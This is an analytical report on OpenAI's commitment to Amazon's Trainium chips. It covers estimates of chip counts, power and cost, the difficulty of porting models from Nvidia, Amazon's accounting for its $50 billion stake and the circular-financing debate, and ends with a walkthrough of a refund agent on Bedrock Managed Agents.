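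These are Amazon's peak speeds for a model that it designed together with the chip, so OpenAI's models could be slower. Faster answers are also not necessarily cheaper. In December 2026 Trainium3SR was in limited preview, and AWS planned to add capacity over the following months.

### Two gigawatts in chips, energy and money

AWS's specifications for Trainium3 do not include its power draw, so any conversion from gigawatts to chips is an estimate. Amazon added more than 3.8 gigawatts of capacity in the year to autumn 2025 and received more than 2.1 million AI chips in the year to March 2026. Dividing that capacity by the number of chips gives about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking. At that rate, 2 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million chips.

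That figure is rough because the two periods differ, some of the power went to ordinary servers, and the chips were a mixture of Nvidia processors and several kinds of Trainium. If a Trainium3 chip and its supporting equipment needed only 1 kilowatt, the order would be 2 million chips. A range of 1 to 2 million seems reasonable if OpenAI takes mainly Trainium3. An order filled mostly with Trainium4 would probably contain far fewer chips, perhaps several hundred thousand, each doing much more work.

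Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium chips across all three generations when TechCrunch visited its chip laboratory after the deal, according to daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*. OpenAI may therefore have ordered about as many chips as Amazon had deployed in total.

Drawing 2 gigawatts for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 17.5 terawatt-hours. Actual use would be lower, because machines stop for repairs and are not always busy. But the companies did not say whether the 2 gigawatts include cooling. Patel and colleagues put the peak overhead of a typical AWS data centre at about 20%. If the figure covers only computing equipment, the sites would need up to 2.4 gigawatts, or 21 terawatt-hours a year.

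Spread evenly, $100 billion over eight years is $12.5 billion a year, or $6.25 billion per gigawatt-year (one gigawatt available for a year). This is an upper limit, because the $100 billion also pays for things other than Trainium. With 1.1 to 2 million chips, the annual spending comes to $0.71 to $1.28 per chip per hour. Electricity would be a small part of that spending, at about $1.05 billion a year for 17.5 terawatt-hours at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

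OpenAI will not have the full 2 gigawatts for all eight years, so the ceiling is too low. If its use rises steadily through 2027, reaches 2 gigawatts at the start of 2028 and stays there until February 2034, OpenAI would get about 13 gigawatt-years instead of 16, and the ceiling would rise to about $7.5 billion per gigawatt-year.

### Moving models from Nvidia hardware

AI developers usually write models in a framework such as PyTorch, and a compiler translates their code into instructions for a particular chip. AWS's compiler and other tools for Trainium are called Neuron. AWS says that existing PyTorch code can run "without code changes", and TechCrunch mentioned a one-line change, but neither claim covers how fast the code will run.

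Patel and colleagues give AWS's own estimates, from December 2025, of how much of the chip's theoretical BF16 speed training used. For a conventional model, it used 43% when it relied entirely on the compiler and about 60% with hand-written kernels, which are small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. For mixture-of-experts models, it used 20 to 30% with the compiler alone and more than 40% with hand-written kernels. If the gap for conventional models applied to OpenAI's whole order, compiled code would need about 2.8 gigawatts to do what hand-written kernels could do with 2.

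OpenAI has a strong reason to write its own kernels. Anthropic already does so for Trainium, and AWS provides a language for writing them. Besides translating Nvidia code, an engineer has to decide when data moves between memory and each core, which engine handles each step, and how to divide the model among the chips. AWS's software initially made this more awkward by presenting each chip as four separate devices with 36 gigabytes of memory each, and AWS did not expect to offer the whole chip as one device until mid-2026. The finer control suits expert programmers but not researchers who want to try something quickly.

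Number formats are another difficulty. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, divides weights into blocks of 16 and stores a scale factor for each block. Trainium3 uses MXFP4, which has blocks of 32 and scale factors that must be powers of two. If the best factor for a block is 1.4, Trainium3 has to use 1 or 2. The error in each number is small, but a model contains billions of numbers, so one that worked well in NVFP4 might need further training or adjustment.

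Trainium3 can avoid some of this by storing weights in 4 bits and calculating in 8. That halves the data it reads compared with 8-bit weights, which is the main benefit during decode. But the chip has no dedicated circuits for converting from NVFP4, so software does the conversion, which takes extra time.

OpenAI would also have to check that its models behave the same way on both kinds of hardware. Even with the same number formats, two chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Engineers can run the same prompts on both and compare the probabilities of each next token, then repeat the full set of capability and safety tests. Agents need particular care because one different token early in a long task can change the actions that follow.

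OpenAI does not have to move all its work to Trainium at once. AWS chose an Nvidia software library for passing a model's working memory between machines, partly so that customers could combine different chips. For example, an Nvidia chip could process the prompt and a Trainium chip could generate the answer. Inference is also easier to move than training, because the chip only has to run the model, not calculate how to adjust it.

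Trainium's software had improved a great deal by late 2026. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) write in *AWS Challenger*, another SemiAnalysis study, that it was once a huge challenge but no longer is. They ran their tests with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. OpenAI has more engineers for software work than most AWS customers, and it can spread the cost over a much larger order.

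### Cost and speed against Nvidia and Google

Jassy repeated his claim of 30 to 40% better price-performance in his annual shareholder letter, where he compared Trainium with "comparable GPUs", according to Rallies' *AWS Trainium Chips Deliver 30-40% Better Performance*. This is hardly more specific than his earlier wording.

Most of Amazon's detailed figures compare Trainium3 with Trainium2. A Trainium3 UltraServer has up to 4.4 times the performance and 3.9 times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, but it has 144 chips instead of 64. Per chip, performance is about 2 times as high and bandwidth about 1.7 times. Amazon also tested GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, and reported three times the output per chip and responses four times as fast. Of Amazon's tests, this is the most relevant to OpenAI, although GPT-OSS is much smaller than the models behind ChatGPT.

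A Trainium3 chip has about half the FP8 speed of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. Tom's Hardware points out that 144 Trainium3 chips match Nvidia's GB300 system, which has 72 processors. It describes the Trainium system as a single rack, but the system takes up two. The comparison also uses theoretical maximum speeds and leaves out cost, which is Trainium's main selling point.

Chen and colleagues provide the best outside evidence. In November 2026 they replayed real sessions of coding agents on Trainium3 and calculated how much work each chip in the test did relative to its total cost of ownership, which includes buying and running the machines. They repeated this at different response speeds, because serving a few people quickly can cost more than serving many people slowly. At every speed, Trainium3 did more work for its cost than any other chip tested except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin. Its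 main weakness was the delay before the first token. Trainium3SR does not directly address this, because it speeds up the later stage of an answer.

Trainium3 also beat Google's TPU if Chen and colleagues included the TPU in that test, as they do in their wider benchmark. Elsewhere in the article, they write less definitely that both Trainium3 and the TPU match or beat GB300 on the cost of producing tokens.

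This is good evidence, and anyone can inspect the benchmark's code and data. It is not completely independent, because Amazon's chip designers explained the architecture to the testers and helped them validate some of the experiments. The cost is also what the chips' owner pays, not what AWS charges. If Trainium3 saves Amazon 30%, Amazon could pass the whole saving on to OpenAI or keep most of it as profit.

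The more serious problem for OpenAI is timing. When it signed the deal, GB300 was the natural comparison. But OpenAI's new Nvidia capacity will use Vera Rubin, according to ABI Research, the one system that beat Trainium3. AWS itself began renting out Vera Rubin machines on 1 December 2026, and Garman said they were two and a half times as good at inference as the GB300 machines. By the time OpenAI uses much Trainium3 in 2027, it will be comparing the chip with a better Nvidia product. Trainium4 may restore Amazon's advantage, but so far Amazon has supplied the only figures for it.

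### Delivery, sites and power

OpenAI said on 1 December 2026 that its use of Trainium would begin to ramp up in 2027, so it is probably running little or nothing on the chip now, ten months after the deal. Neither company has announced how much of the 2 gigawatts AWS has made ready.

*AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Ergo, an OpenAI model sold by AWS, runs on Trainium3 when customers use it through Bedrock. It does not name the hardware for GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI security model also offered on Bedrock. In December 2025, OpenAI's own cluster at AWS used Nvidia GB300 processors and a networking system that OpenAI had chosen, according to Patel and colleagues. Finishing the November 2025 contract would not reduce the Trainium commitment.

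The 2027 start may not be a delay. Amazon and OpenAI gave no starting date in February, and Trainium4 was always due in 2027. Garman's date for Trainium4 is the second half of that year, which suggests that OpenAI will begin with Trainium3 unless it uses very little Trainium capacity in the first half.

Amazon can install chips fast enough to meet the commitment. Jassy said on the third-quarter earnings call that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*), or about 2.25 million a year. If all of them were Trainium3 chips for OpenAI, Amazon could fill the order in 6 to 11 months.

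Other customers also want Trainium chips. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) quotes Jassy as saying in July that AWS would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027. According to Rallies, customers had reserved nearly all of Trainium3 and much of Trainium4 by the time of his shareholder letter. Those reservations may include OpenAI's order. Anthropic also relies heavily on Trainium. Amazon intends to start selling the chips for use outside AWS in late 2027, just as it begins to deliver Trainium4. It also plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years, which will compete with Trainium for buildings and electricity.

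OpenAI and Amazon did not say where the 2 gigawatts will be or who will supply the power. The best public guide is AWS's usual data centre design, which relies mainly on outside air for cooling. Patel and colleagues found that this design had barely changed between a 2021 campus in Virginia and a new AI campus in Indiana. AWS can put air-cooled Trainium3 racks in almost any of these buildings, so it could spread OpenAI's inference over many sites. The larger UltraServers need liquid cooling, so they fit in fewer buildings.

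Patel and colleagues describe a new AWS campus that will grow to 1 gigawatt, next to another 1-gigawatt site where work had also begun by late 2025. Together, the sites would match OpenAI's order, but AWS was building the new campus for Project Rainier, its Trainium programme for Anthropic. AWS commits money to land and power 18 to 24 months before it can earn anything from them, so either it secured much of what OpenAI will use in 2027 before the two companies signed the deal, or it will have to reassign capacity meant for others.

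### OpenAI's other computing contracts

OpenAI committed to 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity and announced 5 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity with the same funding round. The Nvidia capacity meant for inference, 3 gigawatts, is larger than the whole Trainium commitment.

Jon Peddie Research also lists arrangements with AMD, Broadcom, Oracle and SoftBank, some of them much larger than the Trainium commitment. In 2025 OpenAI announced 4.5 gigawatts of data centres with Oracle, 6 gigawatts of AMD processors and 10 gigawatts of its own chips, developed with Broadcom. It has continued to sign smaller contracts since the Amazon deal. In November 2026 it agreed to use 457 megawatts of AMD MI455X capacity, less than a quarter of the Trainium commitment, from the cloud company TensorWave over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026).

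Adding these figures together could count the same gigawatt twice, once in a chip order and again in a cloud contract. The AMD and Broadcom agreements are for chips, which still need a data centre, while AWS and TensorWave rent out finished capacity. Some of the larger announcements also describe long-term plans that companies can change.

Trainium is therefore a substantial but fairly small part of OpenAI's planned computing, and it will have to compete for OpenAI's work with chips from Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI itself. Chen and colleagues already include an OpenAI chip called Jalapeño in their benchmark. If Jalapeño turns out to be cheaper for inference, OpenAI will still have to use the Trainium capacity it has committed to, but it will have less reason to order more.

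## Amazon's money in OpenAI and OpenAI's spending at AWS

Amazon has paid OpenAI $50 billion for shares, and OpenAI has committed to spend $138 billion at AWS, or $2.76 for every dollar Amazon invested.

Amazon has not disclosed any requirement that OpenAI spend the investment at AWS. But money is interchangeable, and OpenAI spends far more than it earns, so some of the $50 billion will in effect return to Amazon as payment for cloud services, which Amazon will count as sales. Critics of similar deals call this circular financing.

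### Comparing the two sums

If its payments were spread evenly, OpenAI would pay AWS $5.4 billion a year under the $38 billion contract of November 2025 and $12.5 billion a year under the $100 billion expansion, or about $18 billion a year in total. The actual payments will be less even because OpenAI's use of Trainium only begins to ramp up in 2027.

Amazon's money went out first. If OpenAI pays evenly under the older contract from November 2025 and starts paying $12.5 billion a year under the newer one in January 2027, it would have paid AWS about $6 billion by the end of 2026 and would pass $50 billion in total in the middle of 2029. Until then, Amazon would have sent OpenAI more cash than it had received.

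AWS also has to pay for the machines, buildings and electricity, so it is better to compare the investment with AWS's profit on the contracts than with its sales. The table below is an illustration, not a forecast, and assumes that OpenAI spends the full $138 billion, at an average of $17.9 billion a year.

| Assumed AWS operating margin | Total profit | Average profit per year | Total profit as a share of $50 billion |
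|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $27.6 billion | $3.6 billion | 55% |
| 30% | $41.4 billion | $5.4 billion | 83% |
| 39% | $53.8 billion | $7.0 billion | 108% |

The highest margin is close to what AWS earned on all its business in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI is probably less profitable than the average AWS customer, because a buyer of its size can negotiate discounts and because AWS's average includes databases, storage and other services that probably have higher margins than rented AI chips. Trainium could raise the margin, because Amazon does not have to pay Nvidia's markup on its own chips.

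The profit would also arrive slowly. At a discount rate of 8%, $53.8 billion spread evenly over eight years is worth about $39 billion today.

Amazon does not need to earn back the $50 billion through AWS if its OpenAI shares keep their value, and any cloud profit would then be extra. If the shares became worthless, a 30% margin on the full $138 billion would not cover the loss, and OpenAI would be unlikely to spend that much.

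### From signed contract to AWS revenue

When OpenAI signs a contract with AWS, Amazon adds the promised spending to its backlog, which is contracted revenue it has not yet earned. Amazon records revenue only as AWS supplies the computing, and the backlog falls by the same amount. If OpenAI pays in advance, Amazon records the payment as a liability until AWS provides the service.

In its first-quarter report, Amazon put the backlog at about $364 billion at the end of March 2026, counting only contracts with original terms of more than a year. Those contracts had an average of 5.5 years left to run. The timing of the revenue depends on how much customers use and whether Amazon meets its contractual obligations, and some revenue can come after the original term. OpenAI's expanded contract includes obligations on the performance of AWS's chips, so AWS bears some of the risk if Trainium underperforms.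 Amazon has not said what OpenAI could do in that case.

The backlog has grown quickly since then, reaching $496 billion at the end of June, according to VectorShift's summary of the second-quarter earnings call, and $578 billion in the third quarter, as 鲍 reported.

Amazon does not disclose OpenAI's share. The table shows what it would be if the backlog still contained the whole $138 billion.

| End of | Backlog | OpenAI's share if all $138 billion remained |
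|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $364 billion | 38% |
| June 2026 | $496 billion | 28% |
| September 2026 | $578 billion | 24% |

The true share is probably a little lower, because OpenAI has been using the older contract since November 2025, but it could be higher if OpenAI has bought more. In its third-quarter results, Amazon listed OpenAI among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements, without giving a value.

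OpenAI accounts for a larger share of the backlog's growth than of its total. VectorShift reports that the June 2026 backlog was about 2.5 times that of a year earlier, which implies about $198 billion in June 2025. Both OpenAI contracts date from the following twelve months, so they could account for up to 46% of the $298 billion increase.

Anthropic accounts for another large part. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally from a small site that tracks computing contracts, puts Amazon's contracts with the two AI developers at $248 billion, which would be 43% of the September backlog. The remaining $330 billion would be two-thirds more than AWS's total backlog in the middle of 2025. If the tally is roughly right, AWS's other customers have also committed to far more spending, without Amazon investing tens of billions of dollars in each of them.

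### How Amazon accounts for its OpenAI shares

Amazon keeps the shares on its balance sheet as an asset, so buying them did not reduce its profit. Its results also exclude OpenAI's losses because it does not use the equity method, in which an investor records its share of a company's profits and losses. Investors must use that method when they have significant influence over a company, which usually means a stake of at least 20%. Under the equity method, a 5.9% stake would have reduced Amazon's profit by about $0.8 billion in the third quarter, when OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion.

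Amazon instead records the shares at the price it paid, then adjusts their value up or down when it can observe a new price, such as when OpenAI sells similar shares to other investors. It also has to write the shares down if they lose value for another reason, such as a decline in OpenAI's business. Either change appears in "Other income (expense), net", which is outside the operating income by which investors usually judge Amazon's business.

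At the end of March, Amazon carried its investments of this type at $48.1 billion, including $32.0 billion of Anthropic shares. That left $16.1 billion for OpenAI and everything else, up from $1.4 billion at the end of December. Amazon had just paid $15 billion for its first OpenAI shares, so it was evidently carrying them at about cost.

Amazon did not mention a gain or loss on OpenAI in its third-quarter results. It said its net income fell from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion mainly because a gain on Anthropic a year earlier did not recur. The lack of an OpenAI gain makes sense because OpenAI's new funding round was still open in the autumn. If OpenAI completes the round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Amazon treats the new shares as similar to its own, Amazon could record a gain of about $23 billion on its $50 billion stake. That would increase its net income but bring in no cash.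 Once OpenAI is listed, Amazon would have to revalue its stake at the market price every quarter, which would make its reported profit more volatile.

Amazon calculates its maximum loss on its AI investments as their carrying value plus any money it has promised but not yet paid. For OpenAI this was about $50 billion at the end of March, made up of $15 billion of shares and the $35 billion commitment. Amazon has since paid the $35 billion, which leaves the total unchanged unless it has revalued the shares. The total excludes the data centres and chips AWS is buying to serve OpenAI, which could also lose much of their value if OpenAI stopped paying.

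### Amazon's capital spending and results

In July Amazon raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from about $200 billion to about $220 billion, compared with $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The total includes spending on robots and satellites, but most of it goes to AWS. Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter. In October Amazon kept the $220 billion estimate, and it expects to spend notably more in 2027, according to 鲍.

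This spending now exceeds the cash Amazon's business generates. In the twelve months to the end of September, operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion, but Amazon reported free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier.

Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus what Amazon spends on property and equipment. It excludes purchases of shares, so Amazon's payments to OpenAI did not reduce it. Amazon made all these payments within those twelve months, and including them would have brought the outflow to $92.4 billion. OpenAI's payments to AWS do increase free cash flow, because they are part of operating cash flow.

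AWS's results have so far been strong enough to support the spending. Its sales grew 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years, and its operating margin was 38.7%, up from about 34.5% a year earlier. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) calculated a second-quarter margin of 39.4% in *Amazon postQ*, written for S&P Global. Judging by VectorShift's figures, an accounting gain on derivatives contributed about 1.3 percentage points of that second-quarter margin.

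These margins do not yet reflect most of the new spending. Amazon spreads the cost of a server over the years it is in use, so the machines it bought in 2026 will reduce profits mainly in 2027 and later. Revenue will also rise if customers use the machines fully, but Amazon will bear the cost even if they don't.

OpenAI matters much more to AWS's AI business than to AWS as a whole. Its average spending of $18 billion a year is about a tenth of AWS's annualised sales of $184 billion. The same spending would equal more than 70% of the annualised sales of AWS's AI business, which were just over $25 billion in mid-2026, according to VectorShift.

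Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. From the current level, 40% growth would add about $74 billion to annual sales in the first year. The newer OpenAI contract, which averages $12.5 billion a year, would provide about a sixth of that. Amazon's forecast would be harder to meet without OpenAI, but it does not depend on OpenAI alone.

Amazon's shares rose sharply after its July results, even though it had increased its spending plans. In October they fell 7% in after-hours trading, partly because of the cash outflow. Jassy told analysts that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and that Amazon could afford the spending.

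### OpenAI's ability to pay

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50% from the second quarter and nearly three times its level a year earlier, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The $13.5 billion loss given above is higher because it includes share-based pay.

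On the adjusted figures, OpenAI's costs rose from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion between the two quarters, or by about $1.24 for each additional dollar of revenue. That is less than the roughly $2.50 OpenAI spent per dollar of revenue in the second quarter. But the total loss still grows when added costs exceed added revenue.

Revenue then seems to have stopped growing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below OpenAI's projections. Two months is a short period, but OpenAI expects revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, more than twice November's annualized pace.

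The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported in early December that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. Cash burn is the amount by which a company's spending exceeds the cash its business brings in. Amazon's $50 billion would by itself cover the 2026 shortfall.

OpenAI can probably pay AWS through the end of 2027. The $122 billion in its March funding round is more than the $85 billion it expects to burn in 2026 and 2027, a forecast that presumably includes its payments to AWS. It also had cash from earlier rounds.

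The later years are less certain, and most of the AWS spending falls in them. In a July presentation, OpenAI projected a total free cash flow of minus $278 billion for 2026 to 2030 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Subtracting the latest estimates for 2026 and 2027 leaves a shortfall of $193 billion for 2028 to 2030. This figure is rough because it combines forecasts from different months.

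OpenAI may struggle to raise that much. It has given investors more time to join its current $20 billion round, and it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Going public would help, but two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to do so at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment about AI improves quickly.

OpenAI also has to pay suppliers other than AWS. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI computing contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The AWS contracts make up 19% of the total. Some of the contracts include optional maximums, so OpenAI may not owe the full amount. Spread over eight years, the full amount would average $91 billion a year, nearly all the revenue OpenAI expects in 2027.

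OpenAI's planned spending on computing has grown during 2026. It gave investors a budget of about $600 billion in February, but its July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Other reports in July gave $750 billion by 2030, perhaps because they counted different costs. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* that OpenAI still considered itself very short of computing power in September.

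OpenAI might also be able to reduce its commitments. Anthropic had to describe its contracts when it went public, and AIStockWire marks most of their value as non-cancellable. OpenAI has published no such filing, and the cancellation terms of most of its contracts are unknown. Under US accounting rules, a company's backlog should generally exclude spending that a customer can cancel without a substantial penalty. If Amazon's backlog includes most of the $138 billion, OpenAI probably cannot cancel without such a penalty. Even then, Amazon could collect only what OpenAI is able to pay.

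### The case that the demand is circular

In Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), Richard L. Wells accuses Nvidia of circular financing. Nvidia had signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, one of its main customers, but invested $30 billion. Wells considers circular financing the deal's real legacy.

The same reasoning applies to Amazon, which also sells computing to a company it has helped to fund. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) describes the investment, without criticising it, as a way for Amazon to trade capital for computing demand and cloud growth.

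Investing in a customer can make a supplier's business look better than it is. Suppose AWS sells OpenAI $100 of computing that costs $61 to provide, and reports a profit of $39. Amazon's investment equals 36% of OpenAI's promised spending, so suppose Amazon also pays OpenAI $36 for shares. AWS still reports a profit of $39, and Amazon has shares worth $36 on paper.

If AWS had given OpenAI a $36 discount instead, it would have reported sales of $64 and a profit of $3. OpenAI would have had the same amount of cash in both cases, and the only difference is that Amazon gets shares when it invests. If the shares are worth $36, Amazon paid a fair price and the profit is real. If they are worth much less, most of the profit was a discount that Amazon recorded as an investment.

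The inflated sales could then lead Amazon to overbuild. Amazon adds OpenAI's promises to its backlog and, as Jassy did in February, cites them as evidence of demand when investors question its capital spending. If OpenAI made the promises only because its suppliers were funding it, Amazon would be building data centres for customers who could not afford them without its help.

OpenAI's rising valuation could hide the problem for a while. More computing helps OpenAI raise money at a higher valuation, which lets Amazon record a gain on its stake. Amazon would then seem to be doing well on both the investment and the cloud contract, even though neither had yet produced much cash from OpenAI's customers.

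Amazon could also lose its investment and its revenue from OpenAI at the same time. If OpenAI failed at the end of 2027, after paying AWS $24 billion on the schedule used earlier, Amazon could lose the $50 billion it paid for its shares and $114 billion of expected revenue. AWS would have to find new customers for up to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity. Oracle, Microsoft and OpenAI's other suppliers would be looking for customers too, so rental prices would probably fall.

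An ordinary cloud customer does not create this combination of risks. If a retailer goes bankrupt, AWS loses its business but owns no shares in it, and the bankruptcy has little effect on the price of AI computing.

### How well the replies hold up

People use OpenAI's products, and many pay for them. Customers paid OpenAI $10 billion in the third quarter. Amazon's investment can cover only 36% of the spending OpenAI has promised AWS, and the other $88 billion has to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

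That reply is only partly convincing because it does not show that customers would pay the full cost. OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg attributed part of its recent growth to aggressive price cuts, according to Dina. Heavy use at a price below cost is evidence that people like the product, but weaker evidence that demand would hold up once investors stopped covering the difference.

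Amazon has a better answer to the charge about AWS's current sales. AWS's quarterly sales grew by about $13 billion between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The older OpenAI contract averages less than $1.4 billion a quarter, and OpenAI had hardly begun to use the capacity in the newer one. Even at twice that average, OpenAI's spending would explain only about a fifth of the growth. Some other AWS customers, including Anthropic, also depend on investors' money, but OpenAI's spending cannot have produced most of AWS's recent results. The charge applies much more clearly to the backlog and the forecasts for 2027 onwards.

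AWS is already short of machines, so it could also rent the capacity to other customers if OpenAI did not need it. In October Jassy said customers were taking the new AI chips almost as fast as Amazon installed them. Growth in the use of Bedrock supports his claim. The number of tokens it processed rose nearly seventeenfold in a year, and Fortune 500 companies spent almost seven times as much on it.

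But Amazon would need new customers when OpenAI was in trouble, and the market could be very different by then. It was already showing some signs of change in early December, when The Information reported that unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates were testing demand for Nvidia's chips. Trainium chips might be harder to rent out than Nvidia's because new customers would have to adapt their software. The buildings and power connections would be easier to reuse because AWS could install other chips.

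Amazon's OpenAI shares may also gain enough value to justify the investment by themselves. Its earlier investment in Anthropic has already brought it very large gains. In the discount example, the AWS profit is real if the shares are worth what Amazon paid. Investors who sell nothing to OpenAI are better judges of that than its suppliers. The slow progress of the current funding round suggests that a valuation of $1.25 trillion may be too high, although Amazon bought at a much lower one.

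Amazon could also survive OpenAI's failure, though it is a serious risk for Amazon's shareholders. Writing off the whole $50 billion would cost Amazon slightly less than three quarters of AWS's operating income at the current rate. Oracle relies far more heavily on OpenAI's contracts and would be in a much worse position.

The criticism is therefore stronger about the risk of joint losses than about false demand. Amazon has tied its investment, its backlog and some of its construction to OpenAI, so it could lose on all three at once. The evidence that AWS's present growth is artificial is weak.

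### Evidence that could settle the dispute

OpenAI's registration documents for its listing should provide the most useful evidence, because they would probably state how much OpenAI must pay AWS each year, whether it can cancel, and how much of its cash comes from customers. If OpenAI's payments to AWS rise in step with its revenue while its losses shrink, customers are funding the spending. The critics are right if OpenAI instead depends on one funding round after another to make the payments, especially rounds led by suppliers.

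The year 2027 will be a good test of whether OpenAI can afford its AWS contracts, because it is due to start using Trainium then and expects its revenue to triple. If revenue comes close to $105 billion without further deep price cuts, $18 billion a year for AWS will look affordable. If revenue stays near $50 billion, the AWS contracts alone would take more than a third of it.

Amazon could publish its backlog excluding OpenAI and Anthropic. Steady growth in that figure would show that companies outside the AI industry also want the capacity. Amazon could also report how much of the capacity reserved for OpenAI is in use, because OpenAI might pay for machines it has no work for.

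The claim that AWS can easily replace OpenAI as a customer is harder to test in advance. Rental prices for AI chips give some indication, but the clearest evidence would come if a large customer gave up capacity and AWS had to rent it out again. If AWS found a new customer within a few months at a similar price, the risk of joint losses would be much smaller than critics fear.

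## The Stateful Runtime Environment and Bedrock Managed Agents

AWS and OpenAI intended the Trainium capacity partly for the Stateful Runtime Environment, their planned system for running agents. Developers who use a stateless API have to write their own software to track what an agent has done, what it is waiting for and what it is allowed to do. AWS and OpenAI planned to sell them that software as a service, and it arrived in April under the name Bedrock Managed Agents.

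### A refund claim through a stateless API

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer claims $400 for a coffee machine that arrived broken, and the retailer's rules require a manager to approve any refund above $200. The manager takes two days to answer. With a stateless API, the retailer's own software has to run the task:

1. The software sends the model the claim, the refund rules and a list of tools, such as an order lookup.
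2. The model replies with a request to look up the order. It cannot reach the order system itself, so the software does the lookup with its own credentials.
3. The software sends the model everything again, plus the order record. The model finds the claim valid and requests the manager's approval.
4. The software saves the exchange in the retailer's database, marks the claim as waiting and messages the manager.
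5. Two days later the manager approves. The software finds the saved exchange, checks that the approval belongs to this claim, and sends it all to the model.
6. The model requests the refund. The software calls the payment system, records the result and has the model write to the customer.

None of this is hard when everything works, but failures make it harder. If the software crashes after the payment but before recording it, a restart could pay the customer twice. The usual protection is to give each refund a unique number, so that the payment system ignores a repeated request. The developer also has to plan for an order system that is down, a manager who never answers, and a colleague who settles the claim in the meantime. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes this as the burden that stateless APIs put on development teams.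 (The word "stateless" also mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.)

Resending the history also raises the cost. If the first request has 3,000 tokens and each of 19 later requests adds 1,000, the software sends 250,000 tokens in total, although only 22,000 of them are new. Amazon (2026) gives a 90% discount on cached input for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on Bedrock, so caching would cut the input cost in this example by about 82%. But a cache is unlikely to survive a two-day wait, so the first request after the manager's approval would probably cost the full price.

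### The same claim in a stateful runtime

With a stateful runtime, the retailer defines the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, then starts a session, a lasting record of the agent's work. The runtime calls the model, passes the model's requests to the tools, saves the results and calls the model again. When the agent needs approval, the session pauses. Two days later, the retailer's software passes on the manager's answer, and the agent continues from where it stopped.

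The table compares where the two designs keep what the task needs.

| What the task needs | Stateless API | Bedrock Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and the agent's earlier steps | The retailer's database | The managed runtime, inside AWS |
| The fact that approval is pending | The retailer's workflow software | The managed runtime |
| Files, such as photographs of the damage | The retailer's file storage | The agent's computing environment and any storage the retailer connects |
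| Permission to use other systems | Credentials of the retailer's software | The agent's own AWS identity |
| A log of what the agent did | Whatever the developer chose to record | A log of every action |
| The official record of the payment | The payment system | The payment system |

The retailer still has to write some code. OpenAI's Agents API, a separate service, runs agents on the same harness as Bedrock Managed Agents. According to *Architecture*, part of that API's documentation, the harness sends certain tool calls to the developer's own code, which has to carry them out and return the results. If that code is unavailable, the agent can remain waiting. A broken link to the approval system could therefore leave the refund stuck, so the retailer needs an alarm for claims that wait too long.

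The runtime does not remove the risk of a double payment either. It can restore the session after a crash, but only the separate payment system's records show whether the money went out, so the retailer still needs the unique refund number.

"Stateful" describes the runtime, not the model. The model still has to process the relevant history at each step, but the runtime now supplies that history. This saves developers work but does not by itself save many tokens.

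The runtime improves reliability mainly because it can resume a task in the middle. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of working, the task succeeds only 82% of the time. If the runtime can repeat a failed step once, and the second attempt is just as likely to work, the figure rises to 99.8%. Retrying helps with temporary faults, such as a lookup that times out, but does little when a model misreads the refund rules, because it may well misread them again.

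### From the February announcement to the April service

In February OpenAI said the runtime would carry four kinds of "working context" from one step to the next. The first is memory and history, which here means the claim and the agent's earlier work on it. The second is tool and workflow state, which would show that the agent had finished the order lookup but was waiting for approval. The third, "environment use", is less clear, but probably covers the files and programs the agent has been using. The fourth is identity and permission boundaries, which limit the systems the agent may use and must still apply when the agent resumes two days later.

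OpenAI suggested using the runtime for customer support that spans several systems, sales operations, internal IT, and finance processes with approvals and audits. It said only that the runtime would be available "soon", while Amazon and OpenAI promised it within "the next few months" in their joint press release.

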